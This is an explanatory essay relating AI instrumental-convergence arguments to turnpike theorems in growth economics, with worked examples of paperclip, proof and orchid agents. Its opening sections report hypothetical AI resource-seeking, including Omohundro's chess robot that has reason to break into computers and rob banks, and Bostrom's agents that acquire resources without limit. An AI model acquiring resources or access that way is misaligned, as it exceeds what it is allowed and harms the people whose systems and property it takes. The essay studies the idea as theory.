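# Whether a goal-neutral bundle of resources exists for AI agents

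## What would a goal-neutral bundle of resources be?

A goal-neutral bundle of resources is a set of resources, in stated proportions, that an agent would want to build up whatever its final goal, meaning what it wants for its own sake. Two bodies of work bear on whether such a bundle exists for AI agents. Writers on AI risk argue that agents with almost any final goal would seek resources like computing power, energy and money. Growth economists have proved turnpike theorems, in which the stocks a planner should build up first do not depend on what the planner wants in the end.

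Suppose one AI agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another wants to produce as many mathematical proofs as possible. The first will eventually need steel wire and machines to bend it, while the second will need processors and a lot of time on them. Both need electricity, and both could use money, buildings, and factories that build more factories. If each agent had fifty years, would they spend the first forty gathering the same things in the same proportions, with the same number of power stations per chip factory?

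Writers on AI risk have mostly dealt with the overlap and left the proportions alone.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so agents with different goals will tend to seek them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) made an early and influential case for it. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that show up unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) listed the resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). The reasoning is that an agent with more of these can do better at almost any goal.

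*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes the usual example, a chess robot whose only goal is to win games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, even though nobody would think of chess as a dangerous goal. It also has a reason to hurry, because resources acquired earlier can be used for longer and whoever gets them first can keep others out.

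The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual definition in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across many different final goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. Bostrom's candidates include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and resources. He lists time, space, matter, free energy and computation as resources, which is Omohundro's list with computing power added.

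On Bostrom's account, an agent may want resources without limit, because a technologically mature agent could process basic resources to serve nearly any purpose and could gather them with very little effort. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use the extra resources to compute how best to use that region and to build defences around it. In a footnote, Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck the count, as long as doing so did not sacrifice anything it cared about.

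There are exceptions, and Bostrom is fairly open about them. An agent without the technology to gather resources cheaply, or to turn raw matter and energy into useful infrastructure, may find that the investment doesn't pay. Rivals of similar power complicate the picture in ways that, Bostrom concedes, nobody fully understands, and a late starter may find that others have already taken everything within reach. An agent with a very high discount rate, one that cares much less about later results than about early ones, may not bother to develop a new technology. (Discounting at a constant rate need not stop expansion, though. It shrinks the present cost of launching a space probe in the far future by the same factor as the present value of what the probe would bring in.)

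The infrastructure exception matters most for a bundle. The paperclip agent and the proof agent both value raw matter and energy only to the extent that each can turn them into what it needs.

More recent definitions have kept the same form. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several, by philosophers including Adam Bales, Leonard Dung and Richard Ngo, and all of them amount to the claim that certain subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals, or for almost any. The paper objects that such claims don't specify how far an agent would pursue those subgoals. Most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, but that is far from pursuing them until the rest of humanity has none. The definitions also don't specify proportions. Knowing that compute and steel are both useful for almost any goal doesn't tell us how much steel an agent wants per unit of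 compute.

### The turnpike

Economists arrived at proportions through a planning problem. A planner has stocks of some goods today, wants a particular mix of goods at the end, and must decide what the economy should produce in between. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow discussed this problem in their 1958 textbook *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*, though *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (Khan and Piazza, 2009) traces the idea to a memorandum that Samuelson wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1949.

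If the end date is far enough off, a planner who wants ships should first move the economy to the proportions at which all its stocks, each helping to produce the others, grow together at the fastest common rate. The economy should keep those proportions for most of the period, and the planner should turn the general stock into ships only in a last phase, called conversion. This works better than starting on shipyards from the first day. The path of fastest balanced growth is called the turnpike, and technology determines its proportions.

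"Turnpike" is an American word for a toll motorway. *Turnpike in optimal control of PDEs, ResNets, and beyond* (Geshkovski and Zuazua, 2022) reproduces the passage in which the three economists introduced the image of a motorway with a network of minor roads beside it. The fastest route between two distant towns uses the motorway, even if that adds some distance at either end, and this holds "no matter where we start, and where we desire to end up". The best route between two villages that are close together and far from the motorway may not use it at all.

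Samuelson (1970), in a Nobel lecture, used the example of a drive from Boston to Los Angeles, in which the driver gets to a major highway quickly and leaves it only at the end to reach the local destination. A driver going to San Diego would cover most of the same road. Samuelson also stated that as the horizon grows, the economy spends an ever larger fraction of its time within any given small distance of the turnpike.

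Paperclips and proofs would then be two destinations at the far end of one road. The analogy has limits, because it matters what kind of goal counts as a destination. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) surveys the many versions of the turnpike theorem that mathematicians have since proved. In the basic one, a controller steers a system from a given start to a given end at the lowest total cost, and the cost builds up along the way according to how far the system strays from a preferred condition. Over a long horizon, the best path stays close to a single steady state except near the beginning and the end. That steady state does not depend on the start or the end, but it does depend on the running cost, and so on which condition the controller prefers along the way.

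An agent that wants a good supply of paperclips every year has a goal about the whole period, unlike an agent that only wants as many paperclips as possible in year fifty. This result does not imply that the first agent would hold the same stocks as an agent that wants a good supply of proofs every year.

### Four senses of "goal-neutral"

Someone who calls a resource neutral between goals could mean four different things.

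The resource might be *necessary*, meaning that every goal requires some of it. Cognitive ability is an example, since an agent that cannot plan at all cannot pursue anything. But more of it is not always better. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, and may prefer less of it if intelligence takes up storage and processing. An example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

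A goal-neutral bundle might be *useful*, in that having more of it never hurts an agent and usually helps. An extra year before the deadline helps both the paperclip agent and the proof agent, and an agent with nothing left to do can ignore it. But a useful resource isn't always tradable, since neither agent can give a steelworks the extra year in exchange for wire.

Money passes that test. It is *exchangeable*, because an agent can trade it for whatever it needs, and both agents would find it useful. They don't have to keep the same share of their wealth in money. The proof agent may hold mostly cash if it rents its processors by the hour, while a paperclip agent that has bought mines and wire mills holds mostly those.

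*Goal-neutral* in the strict sense means that agents want the resources in the same proportions whatever their final goals. Suppose an economy of power stations and chip factories grows fastest with three power stations to every chip factory (an invented figure). If the turnpike result applies, a paperclip agent and a proof agent with enough time would both build towards that ratio and keep to it until they convert their resources into paperclips or proofs. A bundle can be goal-neutral in this sense without being necessary, since an agent that wants a box of paperclips by Friday can make them from wire without building chip factories.

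Turnpike theorems establish that a goal-neutral bundle exists in the strict sense when the horizon is long and the goals concern the end point. The usual claim about AI is only that resources are useful. In the remark about mature technology, Bostrom comes closer to claiming that resources are exchangeable, but makes no claim about their proportions.

Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system should divide resources among its parts so that one more unit would add equally to expected utility wherever it went. Expected utility is how well the agent does by its own standards, averaged over the possible outcomes, so the right division depends on the agent's goal. The same reasoning applies to the resources an agent acquires. Suppose two agents each have 100 units to spend on compute, $c$, and steel, $s$, at equal prices. The paperclip agent's success is $c^{0.2}s^{0.8}$,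 and the proof agent's is $c^{0.9}s^{0.1}$. More of either resource always helps both agents. The paperclip agent does best where $0.2/c = 0.8/s$, so it buys 20 units of compute and 80 of steel. The proof agent does best where $0.9/c = 0.1/s$, so it buys 90 units of compute and 10 of steel.

In that example, however, the resources don't produce anything. Suppose instead that compute and steel could be used to make more compute and steel for several decades. An extra unit in the first year would then be valuable to either agent mainly for what it added to later growth, and the difference between their goals would start to matter only near the deadline. Omohundro's principle would hold throughout, and the two agents could still build up the same bundle. So the usual argument for instrumental convergence neither establishes that a goal-neutral bundle exists nor rules one out. Whether one exists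 depends on how much the resources help to produce one another, how long the agents have, and how easily they can convert the stock at the end.

### What an observer could predict

The distinction matters in practice because people may not know an advanced agent's final goals. Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an agent's intelligence is no guide to its final goals. An observer could still predict something from knowing what the designers intended or, if the agent is a copy of a human mind, from knowing the human. When neither kind of knowledge is available, convergent instrumental reasons are the remaining basis for prediction. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states their promise strongly: an observer who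 knows nothing about an agent's final goals, but assumes a minimum of instrumental rationality, can make non-trivial predictions about its instrumental goals.

How much an observer can predict about an agent depends on which sense of "goal-neutral" holds. If resources are merely useful, the observer can predict only general preferences, such as more compute over less when all else is equal, and Tarsney argues that in many situations even a ranking by power doesn't help. If resources are exchangeable, the observer can predict that the agent will accept payment, but very little about what it will buy. If there is a goal-neutral bundle, an observer who understood the production technology could work out the actual mix of resources and expect the agent to keep to it until fairly near its deadline. Particular actions would still be hard to predict in every case. Bostrom warns that a very intelligent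 agent may find ways of getting resources that nobody has thought of.

A goal-neutral bundle would also make an agent's purchases poor evidence of its goal. The paperclip agent and the proof agent would make similar purchases for perhaps forty of their fifty years, differing only during conversion. Without such a bundle, an agent that buys 90 units of compute and 10 of steel in its first year has already revealed a good deal about its goal.

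## Why does the target not affect the best proportions in turnpike theory?

In turnpike theory, an economy makes its goods out of one another. John von Neumann set out the standard model of such an economy in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). He wanted to know how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything, and in what proportions it would then produce its goods. The model includes no goal beyond growth. A target matters only once a planner has to stop growing the economy and end up with particular goods.

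### Von Neumann's model

The economy has a list of goods and processes. Each process takes one period and turns fixed quantities of some goods into fixed quantities of others. Let $a_{ij}$ be the amount of good $j$ that process $i$ uses up when it runs at unit scale, and $b_{ij}$ the amount of good $j$ that it makes. These numbers form the input matrix $A$ and the output matrix $B$. A process that takes three years counts as three processes with half-finished goods in between. A new machine that survives the year comes out as a different good, a one-year-old machine.

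The planner decides the scale $x_i$ of every process in every period. The only inputs available are the goods that the economy made in the period before, so for every good $j$

$$\sum_i a_{ij}\,x_i(t+1)\;\le\;\sum_i b_{ij}\,x_i(t).$$

This is the feasibility condition. Von Neumann also assumed that doubling all the inputs doubles all the outputs and that labour and natural resources can expand without limit. He assumed that workers consume only necessities, which count as inputs to production, and that everything else goes back into making more goods. He called these assumptions idealisations and thought, without arguing the point, that most of them didn't matter.

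In balanced growth, the scale of every process rises by the same factor $\alpha$ each period, and the feasibility condition becomes

$$\alpha\sum_i a_{ij}\,x_i\;\le\;\sum_i b_{ij}\,x_i .$$

The economy's growth factor is the largest $\alpha$ that any mix of processes can achieve. The stocks that go with that mix, at any scale, make up the turnpike, also called the von Neumann ray.

The model also has prices and an interest factor $\beta$, which is one plus the interest rate. If the economy makes more of a good than it can use, that good has a price of zero. No process earns more than $\beta$ times the cost of its inputs, and the economy doesn't run any process that earns less. Von Neumann proved that quantities and prices satisfying all these conditions always exist, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal and "uniquely determined by the technically possible processes". The proof was hard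 because the conditions are inequalities, so counting equations and unknowns doesn't show that a solution exists. He had to generalise Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

Economists call these the supporting prices. If a planner values all the stocks at these prices, no process can multiply that value by more than $\alpha$ in one period. Most proofs of turnpike theorems start from this limit.

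Only the growth factor $\alpha$ is sure to be unique. Von Neumann pointed out that several mixes of processes may reach the same $\alpha$, so guaranteeing a single bundle requires further assumptions about the technology.

### One recipe for each good

QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* covers a simple case in which each process makes one good and each good is made by one process. The output matrix then drops out of the calculation, and the input matrix lists the inputs needed to make each good.

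Take an economy with two goods, energy equipment and computing equipment, which both wear out in one period. With invented figures, a unit of energy equipment takes 0.1 units of energy equipment and 0.4 of computing equipment to make. A unit of computing equipment takes 0.2 of energy equipment and 0.3 of computing equipment. If each recipe is a column,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2\\0.4&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

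Let $y_t$ be the stocks of the two goods after $t$ periods. Making $y_{t+1}$ uses up $A\,y_{t+1}$, so the feasibility condition is $A\,y_{t+1}\le y_t$. If the stocks grow by $\alpha$ each period and nothing goes to waste, then

$$A\,y=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,y .$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a mix of goods that the matrix rescales without changing its proportions, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2-0.4\lambda-0.05=0$, which gives 0.5 and −0.1. Only 0.5 has an eigenvector with positive amounts of both goods, so the growth factor is $1/0.5=2$. The top row of the matrix then gives $0.1e+0.2c=0.5e$, where $e$ is energy equipment and $c$ is computing equipment, so $c=2e$ and the turnpike proportions are 1 to 2. Making $(2,4)$ takes $0.2+0.8=1$ unit of energy equipment and $0.8+1.2=2$ units of computing equipment, so a stock of $(1,2)$ doubles with nothing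 left over.

This calculation uses only the recipes and has no term for what the planner wants. If computing equipment took less energy equipment to make, the ratio would change. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees that the leading eigenvector exists. As long as the technology doesn't split into parts that can grow without each other, the vector contains some of every good and is unique up to scale.

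Other proportions give slower growth. An agent that kept equal amounts of computing and energy equipment would run short of computing equipment, leave more than half of its energy equipment idle, and grow by a factor of 1.43 per period. An agent that kept three units of computing equipment to one of energy equipment would run short of energy equipment and grow by the same factor.

The supporting prices can be calculated from the same table. At the turnpike, the price of each good must be twice the cost of the inputs in its recipe. For energy equipment this means $p_e=2(0.1p_e+0.4p_c)$, so the two prices are equal, and we can set both to 1. Either kind of equipment then costs 0.5 to make and is worth 1.

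An agent cannot always keep all its equipment in use for long. Suppose it starts with $(1,\,1.8)$, only slightly short of computing equipment, and leaves nothing idle. To use up those stocks exactly, it must produce $(1.2,\,4.4)$, and to use up those, it must produce $(10.4,\,0.8)$. In the third period it would have to make −59.2 units of energy equipment, which is impossible. It does much better to leave 0.1 units of energy equipment idle at the start and grow from $(0.9,\,1.8)$, which loses 3.6% of the value of its stocks once.

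### Paperclips and proofs

Suppose there are also two final products, paperclips and proofs, that are not inputs to anything. A paperclip takes 0.5 units of energy equipment and 0.1 of computing equipment, and a proof takes 0.1 and 0.5. The paperclip agent and the proof agent each have ten periods and start with $(1,2)$.

The simplest plan is to grow for nine periods and convert in the tenth. After nine doublings, each agent has 512 units of energy equipment and 1,024 of computing equipment. The paperclip agent runs out of energy equipment after 1,024 paperclips and leaves about 900 units of computing equipment unused. The proof agent runs out of computing equipment after 2,048 proofs.

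Both agents can do better by adjusting their mix one period earlier. After eight periods, each has $(256,\,512)$. In the ninth, the paperclip agent makes the two kinds of equipment in the ratio 5 to 1, the same ratio as in a paperclip, and ends with about 2,226 paperclips. The proof agent makes them in the ratio 1 to 5 and ends with about 2,327 proofs.

At the supporting prices, the starting stocks are worth 3, and no plan can more than double the value of an agent's stocks in one period. After nine periods, the stocks are therefore worth at most $3\times2^9=1{,}536$. A paperclip and a proof each use equipment worth 0.6, so neither agent can make more than 2,560 of its product.

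In the adjusted plan, the two agents do the same things for the first eight periods, and their different goals affect what they do only in the last two. If an agent instead kept its stocks in the proportions that suit its goal from the start, its stocks would shrink. With five units of energy equipment for each unit of computing equipment, they would shrink to 43% of their size each period, because making energy equipment takes so much computing equipment. With the ratio for proofs, they would shrink to 91% each period.

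The eight identical periods come from the simple plan, which isn't quite the best one. The best plans come within a thousandth of a unit of 2,560, about 15% more paperclips or 10% more proofs than under the simple plan. Under the best plans, the agents begin to depart from the turnpike proportions earlier, by tiny amounts at first. This table gives the computing equipment that each agent holds per unit of energy equipment under its best plan.

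| End of period | Paperclip agent | Proof agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 1.99 |
| 7 | 1.83 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 3.29 | 1.73 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 5.00 |

The ratios zigzag because the paperclip agent wants mostly energy equipment at the end, and energy equipment is made mostly from computing equipment. So the agent builds up extra computing equipment one period earlier, and a little extra energy equipment the period before that. To tell the agents apart at the end of the sixth period, an observer would have to measure their stocks to within about 2%.

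### Radner's proof

The example has only two goods, with one recipe each, but Roy Radner's *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States* (1961, reprinted 1973) proves a turnpike theorem for economies of von Neumann's type with any number of goods. The proof tracks the value of the stocks at the supporting prices and compares the best plan with a crude one.

In the simplest version, a planner wants as many sets as possible of a fixed mix of goods $g$. For the paperclip agent, a set could be 5 units of energy equipment and 1 of computing equipment. Let $T$ be the number of periods and $p$ the supporting prices, so that $p\cdot y_t$ is the value of the stocks after $t$ periods.

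No process can multiply value by more than $\alpha$, so $p\cdot y_{t+1}\le\alpha\,(p\cdot y_t)$. Radner added the condition that only production in turnpike proportions reaches $\alpha$, and that every process off the ray falls short of it. Now choose any distance $\varepsilon$ from the turnpike proportions. All mixes at least that far away fall short by some amount. The shortfall varies continuously with the proportions and doesn't depend on scale, so it has a smallest value $\delta$ above zero. Whenever the stocks are at least $\varepsilon$ away, then,

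$$p\cdot y_{t+1}\le(\alpha-\delta)\,(p\cdot y_t).$$

If a plan spends $\tau$ of its $T$ periods that far from the turnpike, the value of its final stocks is at most

$$p\cdot y_T\le(\alpha-\delta)^{\tau}\,\alpha^{T-\tau}\,(p\cdot y_0).$$

The crude plan gives a lower limit on the value of the best plan's final stocks. It discards any surplus at the start, leaving a stock $s$ in turnpike proportions that then grows by a factor of $\alpha$ every period. If $s$ contains $n$ sets of the target mix ($n$ need not be a whole number), the crude plan ends with $\alpha^T n$ sets. The best plan must end with at least as many, so its final stocks are worth at least $\alpha^T n\,(p\cdot g)$.

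Together, the two limits give

$$\alpha^T n\,(p\cdot g)\;\le\;(\alpha-\delta)^{\tau}\,\alpha^{T-\tau}\,(p\cdot y_0).$$

Dividing both sides by $\alpha^T$ removes the horizon, and rearranging gives

$$\tau\;\le\;\frac{\ln k}{\ln\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\delta}},\qquad k=\frac{p\cdot y_0}{n\,(p\cdot g)} .$$

So the best plan can spend only a limited number of periods away from the turnpike, and the limit is the same for a twenty-period plan as for a two-thousand-period one. The technology fixes $\alpha$, $\delta$ and the turnpike, and the target appears only in $k$.

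The starting stock $(1,2)$ is worth 3. It contains a fifth of the paperclip agent's set, $(5,1)$, and that fifth is worth 1.2, so the agent's $k$ is $3/1.2 = 2.5$. For the proof agent, whose set is $(1,5)$, $k$ is 1.25. Each $k$ also equals the 2,560 ceiling divided by what the agent got from converting directly, which was 1,024 paperclips or 2,048 proofs. An agent whose target already has turnpike proportions has a $k$ of 1, and its best plan never strays from the turnpike by as much as $\varepsilon$.

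Suppose another technology had the same turnpike and prices but met Radner's condition, and that straying from the turnpike by $\varepsilon$ lowered the growth factor by at least a tenth. The paperclip agent could then spend at most eight periods away from the turnpike, and the proof agent at most two. For any target made up of these two goods, even one consisting only of energy equipment, $k$ would be at most 3, so the agent could spend at most ten periods away.

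The target does have to consist of goods that the turnpike contains. An agent on the turnpike makes no paperclips, so if the target were paperclips, $n$ would be zero and the limit would be infinite. The target here is therefore the equipment for making the last period's paperclips.

Radner named two conditions as the most restrictive. One is the value loss off the ray. The other is that the planner's preferences over final stocks are homogeneous. In the version here, that means multiplying the final stocks by ten multiplies the score by ten. The crude plan relies on this, since its score has to rise by $\alpha$ every period. Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips violates homogeneity. Once it can get 32, a wasteful plan scores as well as an efficient one, so the proof doesn't limit how far the agent's plan strays from the ray.

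The criterion also has to concern only the final state, since preferences about consumption along the way do enter the proportions.

An agent could instead want to reach a fixed quantity as soon as possible. Panek (2021), in *The minimal-time growth problem and 'very strong' turnpike theorem*, showed that the fastest route to a distant target also stays near the turnpike for all but a limited number of periods, provided that more distant targets don't become ever more lopsided. Under a stricter condition, a fastest route that reaches the turnpike stays exactly on it until the last period. The condition is that if each quantity in the target is divided by the corresponding quantity on the turnpike, the largest result is at most $\alpha$ times the smallest. In the example, the limit would be 2, and neither agent's target would meet it, because the ratio is 10 for the paperclip equipment and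 2.5 for the proof equipment.

### When straying costs nothing at first

The example doesn't meet Radner's other condition either. At the supporting prices, a unit of energy equipment takes inputs worth $0.1+0.4=0.5$, and a unit of computing equipment takes inputs worth $0.2+0.3=0.5$. Both recipes double value, so every combination of them does too. The agent that started from $(1,\,1.8)$ and used everything had stocks worth 2.8, then 5.6, then 11.2. It had lost no value by then, even though it had 13 times as much energy equipment as computing equipment. In the third period, it had too little computing equipment to use most of its stocks. The most it could then have made was about 2.7 units of computing equipment, whereas doubling the value of its stocks would have given 22.4.

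So there is no $\delta$, and the central step of the proof fails. This failure is common, since it happens in any economy where every good has a single fixed recipe and the turnpike uses all the recipes.

Michio Morishima found a turnpike theorem for economies without joint production, where each process makes only one good, and Lionel McKenzie gave another version. In the two-good example, it is easiest to see why such a theorem holds by working backwards from the end.

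To make $q$ paperclips in the last period, the agent needs stocks of $q\,(0.5,\,0.1)$ just before. To make those stocks, it needs $A$ times as much one period earlier, and $A^2$ times as much the period before that. Any mix of the two goods is a sum of two parts, one in turnpike proportions and one in the proportions $(1,-1)$, which is the other eigenvector of $A$:

$$(0.5,\,0.1)=0.2\,(1,2)+0.3\,(1,-1),\qquad(0.1,\,0.5)=0.2\,(1,2)-0.1\,(1,-1).$$

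Each step back in time halves the turnpike part and multiplies the other part by −0.1. Relative to the turnpike part, the other part shrinks to a fifth and changes sign, which produces the zigzag in the table. After five or six steps back, a paperclip and a proof require almost the same resources. Both recipes have the same turnpike part, 0.2, because a paperclip and a proof both use equipment worth 0.6 at the supporting prices. Far enough from the deadline, the agent needs to know only this number about its final product.

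Forwards in time, the turnpike part doubles each period and the other part grows tenfold, so a small error soon dominates, as it did for the agent that started with 1.8 units of computing equipment. The same happens with real data in Leontief models, which are close relatives of the one-recipe economy. *On the complete instability of empirically implemented dynamic Leontief models* reports that every real-world system researchers had investigated was unstable when run forwards. Versions that run backwards were exceptionally stable.

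The forward instability keeps an agent near the turnpike. An agent that intends to use all of its stocks for five more periods must now hold between 1.999 and 2.002 units of computing equipment per unit of energy equipment. A ratio outside that range would force it to leave equipment idle within those five periods, and idle equipment loses value.

McKenzie's approach turns this into a general method. The von Neumann facet is the set of production plans that reach the full factor $\alpha$ at the supporting prices. Under Radner's condition the facet contains only the turnpike, while in the example it contains every plan that leaves nothing idle. A plan loses value whenever it leaves the facet, so Radner's argument still shows that a long efficient plan stays close to the facet. A further argument, like the one about the next five periods, then shows that a plan cannot stay on the facet for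 long unless it is near the turnpike. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, extended value-loss theorems to models with larger facets. Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, proved that when each industry can choose among a finite number of recipes, efficient plans lie exactly on the facet for most of the period.

These theorems can be slightly weaker than Radner's. For example, an earlier theorem of McKenzie's, from 1963, covers economies in which each process produces one good. It limits the share of the horizon that a plan spends away from the turnpike, while Radner's limits the number of periods.

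The backward argument also needs the matrix to mix the goods properly. Suppose that a unit of energy equipment took only one unit of computing equipment to make, and a unit of computing equipment took only 0.25 units of energy equipment. The growth factor would still be 2 and the turnpike proportions still 1 to 2. But as the agent worked backwards from paperclips, the ratio of computing equipment to energy equipment it needed would alternate between 0.2 and 20. Working backwards from proofs, the ratio would alternate between 5 and 0.8. The target would therefore affect the proportions however far back the agent planned. If the amounts are adjusted for growth and averaged over two successive periods, though, their ratio is exactly 2 in both cases.

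Mathematicians call a matrix primitive if it doesn't cycle in this way. Morishima's *On the Two Theorems of Growth Economics* (1965) showed that without this property the turnpike result holds only in an average sense. An economy avoids such cycles if some good is used directly to make more of itself, as both goods are in the main example, and the technology doesn't split into separate parts.

*Projective Metrics and Economic Growth Models* (Keeler, 1969) gives a complete proof of Morishima's theorem, using a measure of distance that compares proportions and ignores scale. In the main example, this kind of distance between the stocks that any two targets require shrinks with every step back from the deadline, so far enough back both targets require stocks in nearly the same proportions.

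### When the recipes change

This assumes that the recipes stay the same. If an agent found, halfway through, a way to make computing equipment with fewer inputs, the turnpike would move, and a fixed ratio of 1 to 2 would no longer be right.

Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, studied economies without joint production whose technology changes over time. If producers can substitute inputs for one another smoothly enough, long efficient plans still stay close to each other most of the time. The turnpike still exists, but its proportions keep changing and are hard to compute. The paperclip agent and the proof agent would still build up much the same stocks, but an observer could no longer work out the proportions from a single table of recipes.

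## When does goal-specific capital make agents diverge?

Paperclips and proofs suit the turnpike argument because an agent can make either from general equipment in a single period, so it can wait until the end to pursue its own goal. Other goals depend on things that general equipment makes slowly or can't make at all.

Suppose a third agent wants as many orchids as possible, all of one species that grows only from other orchids of its kind. To have one bed of them next period, it needs 0.8 of a bed now and 0.1 units of energy equipment to heat the greenhouse. Without heat the plants die. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) The paperclip agent and the proof agent have no use for orchids, so the beds are goal-specific capital, a stock that serves only one goal. The beds can grow by a factor of at most $1/0.8=1.25$ per period, while energy and computing equipment can double.

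### Technologies that split

The orchids make the technology reducible. QuantEcon defines an independent subset as a set of goods that an economy can produce without using any goods from outside the set. A technology is reducible if it has an independent subset smaller than the full list of goods. Energy equipment and computing equipment together form an independent subset, since neither takes orchids to make. Orchids alone do not form one, because growing them takes heat.

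With the orchid recipe as a third column and orchids as a third row, the input matrix becomes

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0.1\\0.4&0.3&0\\0&0&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.8. The first and last both have eigenvectors without negative entries, so this economy has two possible growth factors. It can double each period without orchids, or grow by a factor of 1.25 each period with them. In the second case, it has 0.8 units of computing equipment and 5.4 beds for each unit of energy equipment.

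Von Neumann excluded such cases by assuming that every process uses or makes at least a little of every good. Otherwise, he warned, the system "might break up into disconnected parts". Zalai (2003), in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, considers the assumption too strong to defend on economic grounds. Thompson, Kemeny and Morgenstern (1956), in *A Generalization of the von Neumann Model of an Expanding Economy*, replaced it with two much weaker conditions: every process uses at least one good, and every good is made by at least one process. They also had to require that the economy produce something of positive value, which the old assumption had guaranteed.

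Under these conditions an economy can have several growth factors, but no more than its number of goods or its number of processes, whichever is smaller. In the simplest example, from Stolwijk's (1987) thesis *Options for Economic Growth in Bangladesh*, three goods each reproduce only themselves. One quadruples every period, one doubles and one stays level, so the growth factors are 4, 2 and 1. For larger economies, *Solutions to the Decomposable von Neumann Model* (Weil, 1970) gives a method for finding all the solutions, using results on how to split a production system into its parts.

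Stolwijk showed that even tiny quantities can greatly change an economy's growth factor, whereas von Neumann thought his assumption mattered little because the quantities involved could be as small as one liked. For example, an economy with two separate goods can have growth factors of 4 and 1. If each process also produces a tiny amount of the other good, the economy has a single growth factor slightly above 4. If each process instead needs a tiny amount of the other good as an input, the single growth factor is slightly below 1.

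The same would happen with the orchids. If a unit of energy equipment took a thousandth of a bed to make, an economy that started with one bed could keep doubling its equipment for about twelve periods before the orchids ran out. In the long run, everything would grow by a factor of slightly less than 1.25 per period. A paperclip agent with a long horizon would then need orchids too, in nearly the proportions above, so orchids would belong to the goal-neutral bundle. A stock is therefore goal-specific only if nothing in the general stock needs it, even in tiny amounts.

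### Basic and non-basic goods

The economist Piero Sraffa reached the same division from the theory of prices in *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960). *Basic and Non-Basic Products* (Roncaglia, 2009) explains that a basic product is used, directly or indirectly, to make every commodity, while a non-basic product is used to make only some commodities or none. In the example, the two kinds of equipment are basic, and orchids, paperclips and proofs are non-basic.

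*A Mathematical Study of the Sraffa Model* (Hall 2012) shows this with a reducible matrix like the one above. When the goods are sorted into basic and non-basic, the matrix has a block of zeros, because making basic goods uses no non-basic ones. We can therefore calculate the prices of basic goods without knowing anything about non-basic goods, but not the reverse. According to *Basics, Non-Basics and Joint Production* (Steedman 1980), Sraffa concluded that methods for making basic goods help determine prices and the rate of profit, but methods for making non-basic goods do not. A better method for making paperclips would therefore give the paperclip agent more paperclips without changing the turnpike.

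Sraffa also constructed a "standard commodity" to address a problem posed by David Ricardo. Relative prices change when wages rise and profits fall, so it is hard to find a measure of value that stays fixed. The standard commodity is a composite of basic goods, made from the same goods in the same proportions. In the example, it contains one unit of energy equipment for every two of computing equipment, which are the turnpike proportions. A stock of $(1,2)$ becomes $(2,4)$, and the surplus is 100% of the inputs at any prices because inputs and outputs contain the same mix. Both theories solve an eigenvector problem, but for different purposes. The subtitle of Schefold's *Von Neumann and Sraffa* (1980) describes the relation as "Mathematical Equivalence and Conceptual Difference".

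Sraffa even discussed something very like the orchids. In an appendix that Sinha (2024), in *Listen to Sraffa's silences*, describes, Sraffa considered "beans", a non-basic good that uses up a very large proportion of itself in its own production. Its rate of profit cannot exceed the ratio of its net output to its input. For the orchids this ratio is $0.2/0.8$, or 25%, while on the turnpike equipment earns 100% a period. To earn as much, orchids would need a price $p$ that satisfies

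$$p=2\,(0.8p+0.1),$$

which gives $p=-\tfrac13$. There is no positive price at which growing orchids pays as well as making equipment. (This is also a counterexample to a remark of Hall's, that the whole economy has the same largest eigenvalue as its basic goods. Here the two eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.5.)

An agent that cared only about growth would therefore never grow orchids, so seeing an agent grow them would be good evidence that it wanted them for their own sake.

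Whether agents diverge depends on whether they can get the specialised stock late. The stock being non-basic is not enough to make them diverge, since paperclips are non-basic too, and the paperclip agent could ignore them for eight periods out of ten.

### When the agent has to start at once

The orchid agent has ten periods, one bed of orchids and the same starting equipment as the other agents, $(1,2)$. If it grew orchids as fast as possible from the first period, it would end with $1.25^{10}\approx9.3$ beds. If it spent the first eight periods building up equipment and still had only one bed when it started growing orchids, it would end with $1.25^2\approx1.56$ beds, however much equipment it had. The paperclip agent's best strategy would therefore leave the orchid agent with about a sixth of the beds it could have had.

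Extra equipment is almost useless to this agent. To heat the orchids for all ten periods, it needs starting equipment worth about 0.33 at the supporting prices. It has equipment worth 3, about nine times as much, and if it had a hundred times as much, it would still end with 9.3 beds. An agent that started with no orchids would end with none. The smallest stock that could keep the orchids heated indefinitely also has a different mix of equipment, with 0.8 units of computing equipment per unit of energy equipment, compared with 2 on the turnpike.

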